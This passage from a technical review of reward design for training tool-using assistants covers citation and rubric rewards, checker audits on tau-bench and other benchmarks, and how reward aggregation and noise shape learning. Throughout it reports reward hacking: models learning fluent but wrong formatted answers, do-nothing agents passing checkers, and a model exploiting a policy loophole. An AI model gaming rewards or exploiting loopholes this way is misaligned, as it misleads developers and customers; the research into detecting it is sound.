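Under this definition, the three claims about refunds score between 0.54 and 0.56, depending on the spread. A perfect answer that cites only rule 7.2 scores at most 0.93. The bonus makes sense for a research report, where one source is rarely enough, but in the airline example it would teach the assistant to look for five more rules that the customer doesn't need.

Both agents cite much better after training, but it is unclear how much the citation reward contributed. Zhu and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% before reinforcement learning to 90.6% after 1,000 steps, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 76.1%. Shao and colleagues used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of that run. When they split one run into two branches, with and without the citation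 reward, both performed about equally well, and Shao and colleagues credit the rubrics with the gains. Zhu and colleagues' own agent improved from 83.9% to 91.5% in precision and from 61.4% to 72.2% in recall, but their main comparison varied only the rubrics and kept the citation reward in every run.

The choice of judge seems to matter less. Shao and colleagues replaced their usual judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with Qwen3-8B, the small model the agent started from, and also used Qwen3-8B to write the rubrics. After 1,000 steps the agent averaged 58.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

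Criteria that come with evidence can also catch false claims that the citation reward misses. Zhu and colleagues collect documents on a topic, then write both the question and the rubric from them. To test the rubrics, they took 750 of their agent's reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors, such as a wrong date. A judge using these rubrics scored the original above the corrupted version in 93.87% of cases. With rubrics written from the question and a web-style search for it, the judge did so in 86.80% of cases.

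### Facts that must lead to the answer

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) begin with the question in *Chaining the Evidence*, whereas all the rewards above begin with what the assistant wrote. They train search agents on questions whose answer depends on a chain of facts, and they worry about agents that guess the end of the chain or use only one of the clues. A reward based only on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful search.

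Before training, a language model divides each question into single facts with placeholders for the things the agent must find. Suppose the customer asks what she would get back if she cancelled the cheapest direct flight to Denver two days after booking. The facts might be:

1. Flight A is the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on 14 November.
2. Under rule B, a customer who cancels flight A after two days gets back only the taxes.
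3. The taxes on flight A are amount X.

A judge first checks whether the final response gives a name for everything a fact mentions, such as HX480 for flight A. It then puts those names into the fact and checks whether the pages the response cites support it. Finally, a program starts from the answer, amount X, and follows the supported facts from one name to the next. The rubric reward is the number of facts the program reaches divided by the total number of facts.

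If the assistant proves all three facts, its rubric reward is 1. If it finds HX480 and rule 7.2 but guesses the taxes, the judge accepts the first two facts, but neither mentions the answer, amount X. The program can't connect either fact to the answer, so the rubric reward is 0 instead of ⅔. Without this connection check, an agent could earn reward for collecting true facts about the wrong thing.

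The total reward is 0 for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3, in proportion to its rubric reward divided by the highest rubric reward in the group. In a group of four right answers with rubric rewards of 1, ⅓, 0 and 0, the totals are 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training then discourages the last two answers, which are unsupported guesses. An outcome-only reward would provide no signal here because all four answers would get the same score. But if the fourth answer is wrong, the advantages become +1.00, +0.46, +0.20 and −1.66, and training slightly reinforces the third answer even though it is still an unsupported guess. The method therefore discourages guessing mainly on questions that the model already answers well.

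Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared this reward with outcome-only GRPO on four search benchmarks. The table gives the share of correct answers, in per cent, for their 30-billion-parameter agent with room for 128,000 tokens:

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Outcome reward only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
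| Outcome and rubric rewards | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

The agent trained only with the outcome reward did no better than the untrained one on average. But with the 64,000-token limit used in training, it scored 16.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.2% for the untrained agent and 17.9% for the agent trained with both rewards. Doubling the limit added only 2.9 points for the outcome-only agent and 6.9 for the agent with both rewards. This would be expected if the outcome reward had taught the agent to stop early with a plausible guess. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on BrowseComp.

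These scores count right answers, so they show that asking for evidence can make a search agent better at finding things. They don't measure whether each claim has the right citation, and the reward doesn't either. The judge reads all the cited pages together, up to 20 of them, and an assistant that cites the flight search for the refund rule and the rule for the price would still pass. (The limit of 20 keeps an agent from citing everything it opened.)

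### Using a human author's citation as the standard

Choosing the right source is part of the same problem. Choi and colleagues reward a model for recovering the citation that a human author used. This reward needs no judge, so it is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it checks whether the model matched one author's choice rather than whether the source supports the claim.

Authors may cite a paper to give credit for an idea, point to background reading or name the origin of a data set, and some copy references they haven't read. The reward can therefore reinforce a citation that doesn't support the sentence. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave evidential support and alternative citations to later stages of a larger system. They audited 100 sampled records to check whether the program had extracted the passage and identified the cited paper correctly, and 99 passed. The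 audit didn't test whether the paper supported the passage.

Matching words is also fairly effective in this task. A simple program that searched for the first eight content words of each passage and took the top result found the author's paper in 35.45% of cases, compared with 59.75% for the trained model.

For the airline, the equivalent would be a log of the rules that human agents cited to customers. If the agents usually pasted a link to the general refund page, the assistant would learn to do the same.

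### Cases that are hard to judge

The claim "If you cancel tonight, you'll get $164 back" depends on two sources, the price of HX480 and rule 7.2. Neither supports the claim alone, so a checker that judges them one at a time rejects a correct answer. Huang et al. and Shao et al. avoid this by joining the sources before checking whether they support the claim. But joining also makes it easier to combine facts that don't belong together. For example, a judge given the HX480 listing and rule 7.3 together could accept that the ticket is refundable at any time if it overlooks the fare class that rules this out, which may be a single word in the listing.

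Huang and colleagues checked 30 answers from their best model for remaining errors. The percentages they report correspond to 19 errors. In ten, the model misread a single passage, and in two it combined passages incorrectly. Six were unnecessary citations, and in one the model reported a passage correctly but cited the number of a different one. The sample is tiny, but misreading one source was clearly a bigger problem than combining several.

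Partial support is hard to score because the seriousness of an error has little to do with its length. Zhu and colleagues instruct the judge to choose "fully supported" if the source supports most of the information in the statement, and "partially supported" if a small part is missing from the source or contradicts it. If the assistant writes that economy fares are refundable in full within 48 hours of booking, only one number differs from rule 7.2. A judge following these instructions would give the claim at least half marks, although a customer who relies on it could lose $164 minus taxes. It would be safer to make contradiction a separate verdict with a score of 0, and to keep half marks for details the source doesn't mention.

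The score also depends on how finely the program splits the answer. The second of the three refund claims says that the money goes back to the card and arrives within five days. It scores 0.67 as one claim, but splitting it in two gives scores of 1 and 0, an average of 0.5, and the total reward drops from 0.60 to 0.57. In Zhu and colleagues' system, whatever the agent puts inside one citation tag counts as one claim, so it can put a doubtful detail in the same tag as a well-supported fact and get partial credit for both.

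A developer may want to score the answer and the citation separately because a true claim can cite the wrong source. If the assistant correctly explains the 24-hour deadline but cites rule 7.3, the support check should reject the citation. Ground-GRPO then gives the statement a total score of 0, which doesn't reflect that the explanation was correct. Huang and colleagues apply the penalty to the sentence and its citation but still reward the answer for the fact, so the training signal is more specific about what to change.

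Every reward in this section that checks support can miss conflicts between sources, because the checker reads only what the answer cites. Suppose the search returns rule 7.2 and an old help page that contradicts it, saying "Economy tickets are refundable for 48 hours." If the assistant cites only the help page and promises 48 hours, the page fully supports the claim, and the checker isn't given rule 7.2. A developer could give the judge everything the search returned and ask whether anything contradicts the claim, but this takes more compute and requires a policy for settling conflicts. An airline's policy is easy to write, since the fare rules take precedence over help pages. On the open web, the judge would have to decide which source to trust, and the better answer is often to report the disagreement.

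Finally, a source can support a claim that the model didn't get from it. This could happen with GopherCite, which wrote each claim before it chose a quotation. In Huang and colleagues' ELI5 data, the five retrieved passages contained 9.13% of the expected facts, yet ChatGPT's answers contained 13.47%, so at least some of those facts must have come from memory. The support check can't detect that a claim came from somewhere other than the source, but tests that alter the evidence can.

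## Testing the checker before training on it

A developer can find many of a checker's errors before training by running it on attempts whose correct verdict is known. Reading the checker's code rarely reveals them all. Its past scores don't either, because a low score can result from a weak model or a faulty checker. *Veritas*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, describes such a test and applies it to the checkers of six published benchmarks.

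### Attempts with known verdicts

For benchmarks like τ²-bench, the test starts from the task author's reference solution. A program uses it to make four kinds of attempt:

- the reference solution itself, which must pass
- a no-op, which does nothing and must fail
- near-misses, which lack one step or have one argument shifted to a neighbouring value, and must fail
- equivalents, which add something harmless, such as an extra search, and must pass

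The developer runs the checker on all of them three times, and no verdict may change between runs.

The table shows the test applied to the Denver booking. The checker, from τ-bench, compares the databases and searches the assistant's messages for "24 hours" and "7.2".

| Attempt | Correct verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Books HX480 and explains rule 7.2 (reference) | pass | pass |
| Does nothing | fail | fail |
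| Announces a booking without making the call | fail | fail |
| Books HX480 for 15 November | fail | fail |
| Books HX480 with two bags | fail | fail |
| Searches the fare rules twice, then books and answers correctly | pass | pass |
| Books correctly, but says that rule 7.2 allows refunds only after 24 hours | fail | pass |
| Books correctly and explains rule 7.2, but writes "within a day" | pass | fail |

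The checker correctly handles every change to the tool calls but fails on both changes to the wording. A program that varies only the calls would never produce those wording changes, so whoever writes a task with a cited answer also has to write near-misses in prose, for example by changing the deadline or citing the business-fare rule.

The set of attempts used to test the checker needs testing too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues delete one check from the checker and see whether any verdict changes. If the developer here deletes the text check and tries only the attempts with altered calls, no verdict changes, so those attempts don't test the text check. An attempt that books the right flight but ignores the question about refunds would test it, because that attempt fails with the text check and passes without it.

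When the checker's verdict differs from the expected one, a person has to decide which is wrong, because an altered solution can still be correct. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, researchers made 133 attempts by cutting or corrupting the reference solutions, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. Thirty-four of those still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut removed only a line that printed output. The other ten revealed errors in the tests.

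### The audit of τ²-bench

Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran this test on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 89 of them, the checker gave the right verdict on every attempt. On 33 others, it rejected the no-op but accepted at least one near-miss. It rejected 53% of the near-misses on these 33 tasks on average, so an assistant that skips a step or gets one argument slightly wrong on them has about an even chance of passing.

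The paper doesn't break down the accepted near-misses by kind, so it is hard to tell how many would matter to a customer. Leaving out a booking is serious, but leaving out a lookup may be harmless if the assistant already has the information.

No checker rejected an equivalent, but the equivalents were easy cases, such as an extra search. They don't show whether a checker would accept a route to the goal that the task's author didn't foresee.

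On the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, typically because the customer asks for something the policy forbids and the assistant should refuse. As with customers who only ask a question, only a check for required text could catch an assistant that does nothing. Twenty-three of the 24 tasks have no required text, so such an assistant gets full marks on them.

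Researchers had already reported this problem in the original τ-bench. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that did nothing, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent that output all the data scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. In one task, the agent should look up a ticket, find that it is non-refundable and deny the refund. Because the checker requires no text, it can't distinguish an agent that does this from one that does nothing.

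Suppose a developer trains on that task, and a group of four attempts contains one proper refusal, one refusal made without looking up the ticket, one silent attempt and one improper refund. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first three attempts each get an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces silence as much as the proper refusal. Requiring the assistant to name the rule behind its refusal would catch the silent attempt. The developer could also add a matching task in which the customer is entitled to a refund, so a model that always refuses would lose reward.

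### Errors in the answer key

The test assumes that the reference solution is correct. If it has the wrong flight, the checker accepts the wrong booking, treats the right one as a near-miss, and still appears to work perfectly.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They began with tasks that almost every model failed and tasks that stronger models failed relatively more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the transcripts, the policy and the answer key to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

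They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation.
- In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify which reservation to cancel.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading was wrong. In one of these, the customer's name didn't match the name in the database.

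Across 13 models, the average share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%. The do-nothing agent scores 38% however often it repeats each task, well above the models' average on the full set.

People don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty. An earlier manual audit by Amazon AGI flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list, and the two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. The language models flagged many more. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, so it is more useful for finding tasks to review than for deciding which ones are faulty.

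In training, an unsolvable task mostly wastes computation, because every attempt gets a reward of 0. An answer key that breaks the policy can do more harm. If the key requires cancelling a booking that the policy says must be kept, an assistant can earn the reward only by breaking the policy.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the answer key is wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes an airline task in τ²-bench in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the answer key is a refusal. The model instead found an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, according to the passage quoted in *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025). It upgraded the cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for the higher class. The benchmark marked this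 as a failure.

Anthropic's system card for the model, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes the behaviour less approvingly, as exploiting a loophole. It also reports that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated its intent to prevent any path to a modification. If the airline is happy to sell the upgrade, the checker rejected a good solution, but if basic economy is supposed to be final, the checker was right and the policy was badly worded. A developer should decide which is intended before training and write the policy and the expected database to match.

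Mechanically generated equivalents would not have revealed the problem, because the solution that uses the upgrade makes different calls and leaves the database in a different final state. Someone has to read what capable models do, especially on tasks where they score worse than weaker models.

### Repeating the test on a judge

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, unlike a program that compares two databases. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with 500 tasks. The same judge grades every task by comparing the answer with a list of factual claims, and its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%.

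| Test | Correct result | Tasks on which the judge erred |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | all claims fulfilled | 25 |
| The same input twice, at temperature zero | same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | accepted | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | accepted | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | rejected | 40 |

The judge's verdict changed on 14% of tasks even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's output as repeatable as possible. If a group contains only two identical attempts and the judge accepts just one, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, although there is nothing to learn from the difference. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce such errors, but it wouldn't help with paraphrases that the judge consistently rejects.

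The errors with numbers are avoidable, because a program can work out whether two numbers differ by more than 5%. A developer could have the judge find the number in the answer and leave the comparison to the program.

### Checkers that a language model writes

Writing and testing a checker for every task takes a lot of work, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues also built Veritas, a system in which a coding agent writes the checkers. For τ²-bench, the agent receives the task, the list of tools and the initial database, but no reference solution or attempts at the task.

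The researchers added the system's rule that the database outranks the dialogue after they saw generated checkers accept attempts whose dialogue contradicted the database.

In one banking task, for example, the assistant must verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. The researchers took a correct attempt and removed only the call that creates this record and the call's result. A checker written by an ordinary coding agent passed the altered attempt because it accepted either the record or a conversation in which the customer gave details such as her date of birth. The checker from Veritas required the record, so it rejected the attempt. Requiring a record doesn't help with requirements that leave no trace in the database, such as asking for consent before booking.

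Another difficulty is that a task often depends on rules it doesn't state. In airline task 24, a customer with silver membership wants a basic economy flight and asks to use her full free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one free bag, but the agent that writes the checker doesn't see the policy. Claude Code, working without Veritas's additions, looked at existing basic economy bookings, found none with bags, and concluded that the allowance was zero. Its checker then rejected a correct booking with one bag.

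With the additions, Claude Code could search a library of rules taken from other tasks. It found that silver members get two free bags in ordinary economy, guessed that basic economy allows one fewer, and wrote a checker that accepted the booking. The guess was correct, but Claude Code never found the actual rule. A developer who has the airline's policy should give it to whoever writes the checker.

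The researchers compared checkers by their agreement with the official verdicts, measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On τ²-bench, Veritas scored 0.79 and the best ordinary coding agent scored 0.73. That 0.06 lead is uncertain because two runs of the coding agent with the same setup differed by 0.08.

The generated checkers were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas rejected 97% of no-ops and 89% of cut or corrupted solutions, but accepted only 45% of reference solutions. One cause is that the agent writing a checker may try to solve the task itself and then accept only its own answer. In a task about protein sequences, another vendor's agent did this, got the answer wrong, and wrote a checker that rejected the only correct solution. Veritas instructs its agent to use the loosest comparison that separates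 right answers from wrong ones. Without this rule and its other principles for writing checkers, its agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar tendency in tests that language models wrote to repair faulty coding benchmarks. In 61.9% of cases, these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues found the opposite tendency in official checkers. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, 91 of the 158 suspected errors that remained after a review made the checker too lenient, and 29 made it too strict. One checker for a data-processing task compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". On *DeepSWE*, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 checkers gave full marks to the reference solution after the researchers removed part of it.

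The contrast holds on Terminal-Bench, where the researchers tested both kinds of checker, but it may not hold elsewhere. Removing pieces of a correct solution can only show that a checker is too lenient, but many faulty answer keys in τ-bench cause reasonable attempts to be marked wrong. The MCP-Atlas judge was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues did not train any models with their generated checkers, so their results don't show whether closer agreement with official verdicts leads to better training.

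### How errors weaken the training signal

A simple theory connects a checker's error rates to how fast a model learns from it. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and ρ₋ the share of correct attempts that it rejects. A correct attempt then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one ρ₊, and the gap between them, 0.7 in the earlier example of random errors, is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

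Gupta and Joshi explain that the training signal shrinks by this factor, provided that the errors depend only on whether the attempt is correct.

On the 33 leaky tasks in τ²-bench, the checker accepted an average of 47% of near-misses and rejected no equivalents. If these rates held for all attempts, ρ₊ would be 0.47, ρ₋ would be 0 and J would be 0.53, so the signal would be about half as strong as with a perfect checker. This is only an illustration, because real wrong attempts include gross errors that the checker catches more easily. On the same assumption, Veritas's strict checkers on Terminal-Bench, with ρ₊ = 0.11 and ρ₋ = 0.55, would have J = 0.34.

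GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out this case. If q is the share of all attempts that the checker accepts, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage is (1 − ρ₋ − q)/σ for a correct attempt and (ρ₊ − q)/σ for a wrong one. Subtracting the second from the first gives J/σ.

The table gives this gap for a large group of attempts, first with a perfect checker and then with ρ₊ = 0.47 and ρ₋ = 0.

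| Correct attempts | Gap, perfect checker | Gap, leaky checker | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.06 | 32% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.37 | 71% |

The loss is greatest on hard tasks. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, but when only one attempt in ten is correct, the leaky checker also accepts nearly half of the other nine, so the correct attempt gets a much smaller advantage.

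Rad and colleagues then describe how the share of wrong attempts, p, changes during training:

change in p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is a constant that sets the speed of learning. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because training can compare right and wrong attempts only if the model produces both, and again because a given change in the model's preferences has little effect on p when p is close to 0 or 1.

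Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves. If J is above 0, wrong attempts become rarer. If J is 0, nothing changes on average, and if J is below 0, the model gets worse. According to this theory, training with a checker whose J is 0.53 eventually produces as good a model as training with a perfect checker, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction about J's sign by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

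In practice, noise can also lower the final score, because training stops after a fixed number of steps. Gupta and Joshi report that with J = 0.3, the model in these experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. J alone therefore doesn't determine the final score. It also doesn't explain why the Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, since J was 0.4 there and the theory predicts only slower learning.

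### Why systematic errors do more harm

The theory assumes that the checker's errors are random, but on the near-misses in τ²-bench, a checker that compares databases accepts the same mistake every time.

Suppose a checker for airline bookings doesn't test the number of bags. Out of every 100 wrong attempts at the start of training, it rejects 53 that have other errors and accepts 47 whose only error is leaving out the bag. J is 0.53, as before. But a booking without the bag earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct booking, so training never discourages leaving it out.

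Meanwhile, training makes the other errors rarer. Once they drop from 53 to 5, the checker accepts 47 of the remaining 52 wrong attempts (90%), and J falls to 0.10. The error rate the developer measured before training no longer applies. If leaving out the bag is also easier than including it, the model may do it more often. If the checker instead accepted a random 47% of wrong attempts, a booking without the bag would earn 0.47 on average and a correct one 1, so training would gradually remove the mistake.

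The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* support this explanation. The false positive for the word "python" ruined training when it occurred every time, but not when it occurred half the time. At a rate of 80%, it delayed learning considerably without causing a full collapse. One model's reward first fell as if it would collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

The harm also depends on whether the model can find the error. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss in accuracy depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training. When the checker wrongly accepted answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%, about 21 points below the result with a faultless checker, whereas accuracy collapsed with the "python" error.

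Systematic errors do not always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about a hundred. The original tests consistently accepted certain wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But after 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, and the share of false positives had not grown.

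A likely reason is that each task's tests accepted different wrong programs, so no single habit earned extra reward across tasks. By contrast, an assistant that leaves out bags can make the same mistake on every booking. The result also comes from small models trained briefly, so it doesn't rule out harm in larger ones.

The same study includes a way to find such errors before training that takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The tasks with the most such programs were largely the ones where the original tests later rewarded wrong code (rank correlation 0.80).

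A developer could do the same for the Denver booking by sampling attempts from the untrained assistant and comparing the checker's verdicts with those of people who have read the transcripts and the database. The sampled attempts show which mistakes the model makes, which can't be learned from near-misses constructed to test what the checker would accept. Because the mix of mistakes changes as the model learns, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

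## Combining the checks and crediting the right turn

GRPO needs a single number for each attempt, so the developer has to combine the scores for the booking and the citation. The developer also has to decide whether to reward the attempt as a whole or individual turns within it, such as the search or the booking call.

### Sums, products and gates

Suppose that in rollout A the assistant books the wrong flight but cites the fare rule perfectly, scoring 0 for the booking and 1 for the citation. In rollout B it books the right flight but cites poorly, scoring 1 for the booking and 0.4 for the citation. With weights of 0.3 for the booking and 0.7 for the citation, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so A earns the higher reward despite the wrong booking. Multiplying the two scores instead gives A 0 and B 0.4.

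A weighted sum also ranks B above A once the booking's weight exceeds 0.375. But that ranking isn't enough, because GRPO reinforces every rollout that scores above its group's average. The table adds rollout C, which books correctly but cites nothing, and rollout D, which neither books correctly nor cites anything. Each reward is followed by its advantage in brackets. The last column shows a gated reward, which is zero if the booking is wrong and otherwise 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for the citation.

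| Rollout | Booking | Citation | Sum, 0.3 and 0.7 | Sum, equal weights | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.70 (+1.13) | 0.50 (+0.29) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.99) |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 (+0.68) | 0.70 (+1.06) | 0.40 (+1.73) | 0.82 (+1.15) |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.30 (−0.35) | 0.50 (+0.29) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.70 (+0.84) |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 (−1.46) | 0 (−1.64) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.99) |

With equal weights, B comes first, but training still reinforces A's wrong booking as strongly as C's right one. The product suppresses A but also treats C like D, which did nothing. Only the gate reinforces both correct bookings and suppresses both failures. That suits an airline, because the right ticket matters more to a customer than a perfect citation.

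Products and gates have drawbacks too. If no attempt in a group books the right flight, they give every attempt 0 and provide no training signal, whereas with a sum the model can still learn to cite. Products also accumulate the errors of their checks. If an attempt must pass four checks, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good attempts independently of the others, the product rejects 34% of good attempts. A gate is also vulnerable to errors in the check it depends on, so gating on a database comparison is safer than gating on a judge's opinion.

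Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving the citation a small weight doesn't always keep its influence small. Suppose all four attempts book the right flight and have citation scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The gated rewards range only from 0.82 to 0.88, but the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the four citations were equally good and the judge's scores differed only by chance, training would still favor the last attempt over the first, with advantages just as large.

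### Reward hacking caused by the sum

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed sum can lead to reward hacking even when every check in it is sound. When different combinations of scores add up to the same total, as for A and C with equal weights, the model raises its total in whichever way is easiest. Once most attempts take the easy way, few groups contain an attempt that does the hard part well, so training can rarely reinforce it.

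Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards: one for a correct answer, one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags, and one for staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40 of a training run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy component fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earned two of the three points.

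Training with an equal sum of the rewards cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on three tests from 55.92% to 37.53%. Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to each of the other rewards raised the result only to 45.92%. With those weights, a wrong answer with good format and length still earns as much as a right answer with neither. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model improved under the equal sum, from 8.49% to 15.87%, so a fixed sum doesn't always lower accuracy.

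Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights during training. Each reward gets a priority

U = S × V × P

where S is large if the reward's average lags behind the average of all the rewards, V is large if its scores vary a lot, and P is large if it has stopped improving. The weight is the reward's share of all the priorities, multiplied by the number of rewards, so the average weight stays at 1. Suppose the airline assistant averages 0.9 for citations and 0.3 for bookings. If V and P are the same for both, the formula with the researchers' usual setting for S gives bookings a weight of 1.79 and citations 0.21.

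The adaptive weights raised the Qwen model's accuracy on the mathematics tests to 60.72%, but lowered the share of its answers with the right format to about 70%, from 94% under the fixed sum.

Yuan and colleagues ran the same comparison on answers with citations, using one reward for correctness and one for citation quality. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Model | Training | ASQA correctness | ASQA citations | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citations |
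|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | None | 52.10 | 57.89 | 22.17 | 38.99 |
| | Fixed sum | 58.75 | 82.76 | 18.00 | 44.62 |
| | Adaptive weights | 63.90 | 89.60 | 23.50 | 59.51 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None | 45.80 | 54.74 | 21.67 | 38.87 |
| | Fixed sum | 60.01 | 90.29 | 14.83 | 71.71 |
| | Adaptive weights | 66.10 | 93.80 | 65.33 | 76.98 |

On ELI5, the fixed sum improved both models' citations but made their answers worse. In one example, the retrieved text contained the right answer, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never named him. On ASQA, both the citation and answer scores rose under the fixed sum.

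The Llama model's jump to 65.33% on ELI5 looks suspiciously large. In the ELI5 data that Huang and colleagues used, even ChatGPT's answers contained only about 13% of the expected facts. Yuan and colleagues used different samples of the data, but that is unlikely to explain such a difference. An entailment model scored correctness in both training and testing, so the Llama model may have learned to write answers that get high scores from that model. The main results also come from single training runs, and none of the experiments involved tool use.

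Yuan and colleagues compared ways of weighting a sum, but didn't test a gate. On the mathematics problems, a gate on accuracy would have given every short wrong answer 0.

It is hard to predict which reward will lag. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models with ToolRL's format and correctness rewards, weighted equally. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward rose quickly only after that, although other researchers found that models learn the format quickly. Developers should therefore plot each reward separately, because the total doesn't show which one is lagging.

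He, Bi and colleagues worry that small random variations in a reward the model has already mastered can drown out the reward it is still learning. GDPO, a proposed improvement on GRPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them up. This can make the noise worse, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns tiny differences into large ones.

GDPO doesn't solve the airline's problem either. For the four rollouts in the table, it separates A from C but scores A higher, even though A has the wrong flight and C has the right one. A gets +0.59 and C gets +0.14, before a final rescaling over the whole batch.

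*SAW* weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that has become uniform counts for less. On the Berkeley leaderboard, this improved GRPO and GDPO by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

Both methods of adapting the weights could give the most weight to the least reliable check when one of the checks is a judge. A judge whose verdicts are partly random produces scores that vary and don't improve, and the formulas give more weight to checks with such scores.

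### Rewarding single turns

Because a low reward for a whole attempt discourages its good steps along with its bad ones, Modecrua and colleagues scored each turn separately on τ-bench's airline tasks. These were their initial rewards:

- 1.0 for a call that exactly matches one of the task's reference calls
- 0.5 to 0.99 for a call to the right tool with some of the right arguments
- 0.3 for a look-up, such as a flight search
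- 0.1 for a call that changes the database but isn't in the reference
- 0 for a message without a call
- −0.1 for a call that causes an error
- −0.2 for a repeated call

The partial match gives partial credit within one call. A call that books HX480 for the wrong day gets four of five arguments right and scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.9.

The researchers used a variant of GRPO called MT-GRPO, which compares the attempts in a group turn by turn. The advantage of turn k is

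A(k) = (sum of the normalized turn rewards from turn k to the end) + (normalized outcome reward)

The outcome reward is 1 if the final database is right and 0 otherwise. Look-ups are so common that the 0.3 reward for one barely distinguishes attempts, and normalizing reduces it to about +0.05. In a failed attempt, the outcome reward of 0 normalizes to about −0.87. The look-up's total is then about −0.82, so training discourages it even though its own reward was positive. For example, an assistant that correctly searched for flights and then booked the wrong one would become less likely to search.

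This explanation is incomplete, because the outcome adds a positive number when an attempt succeeds. Modecrua and colleagues found that look-ups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so the two effects should roughly cancel. It isn't clear why the average advantage they report for look-ups is as low as −0.65.

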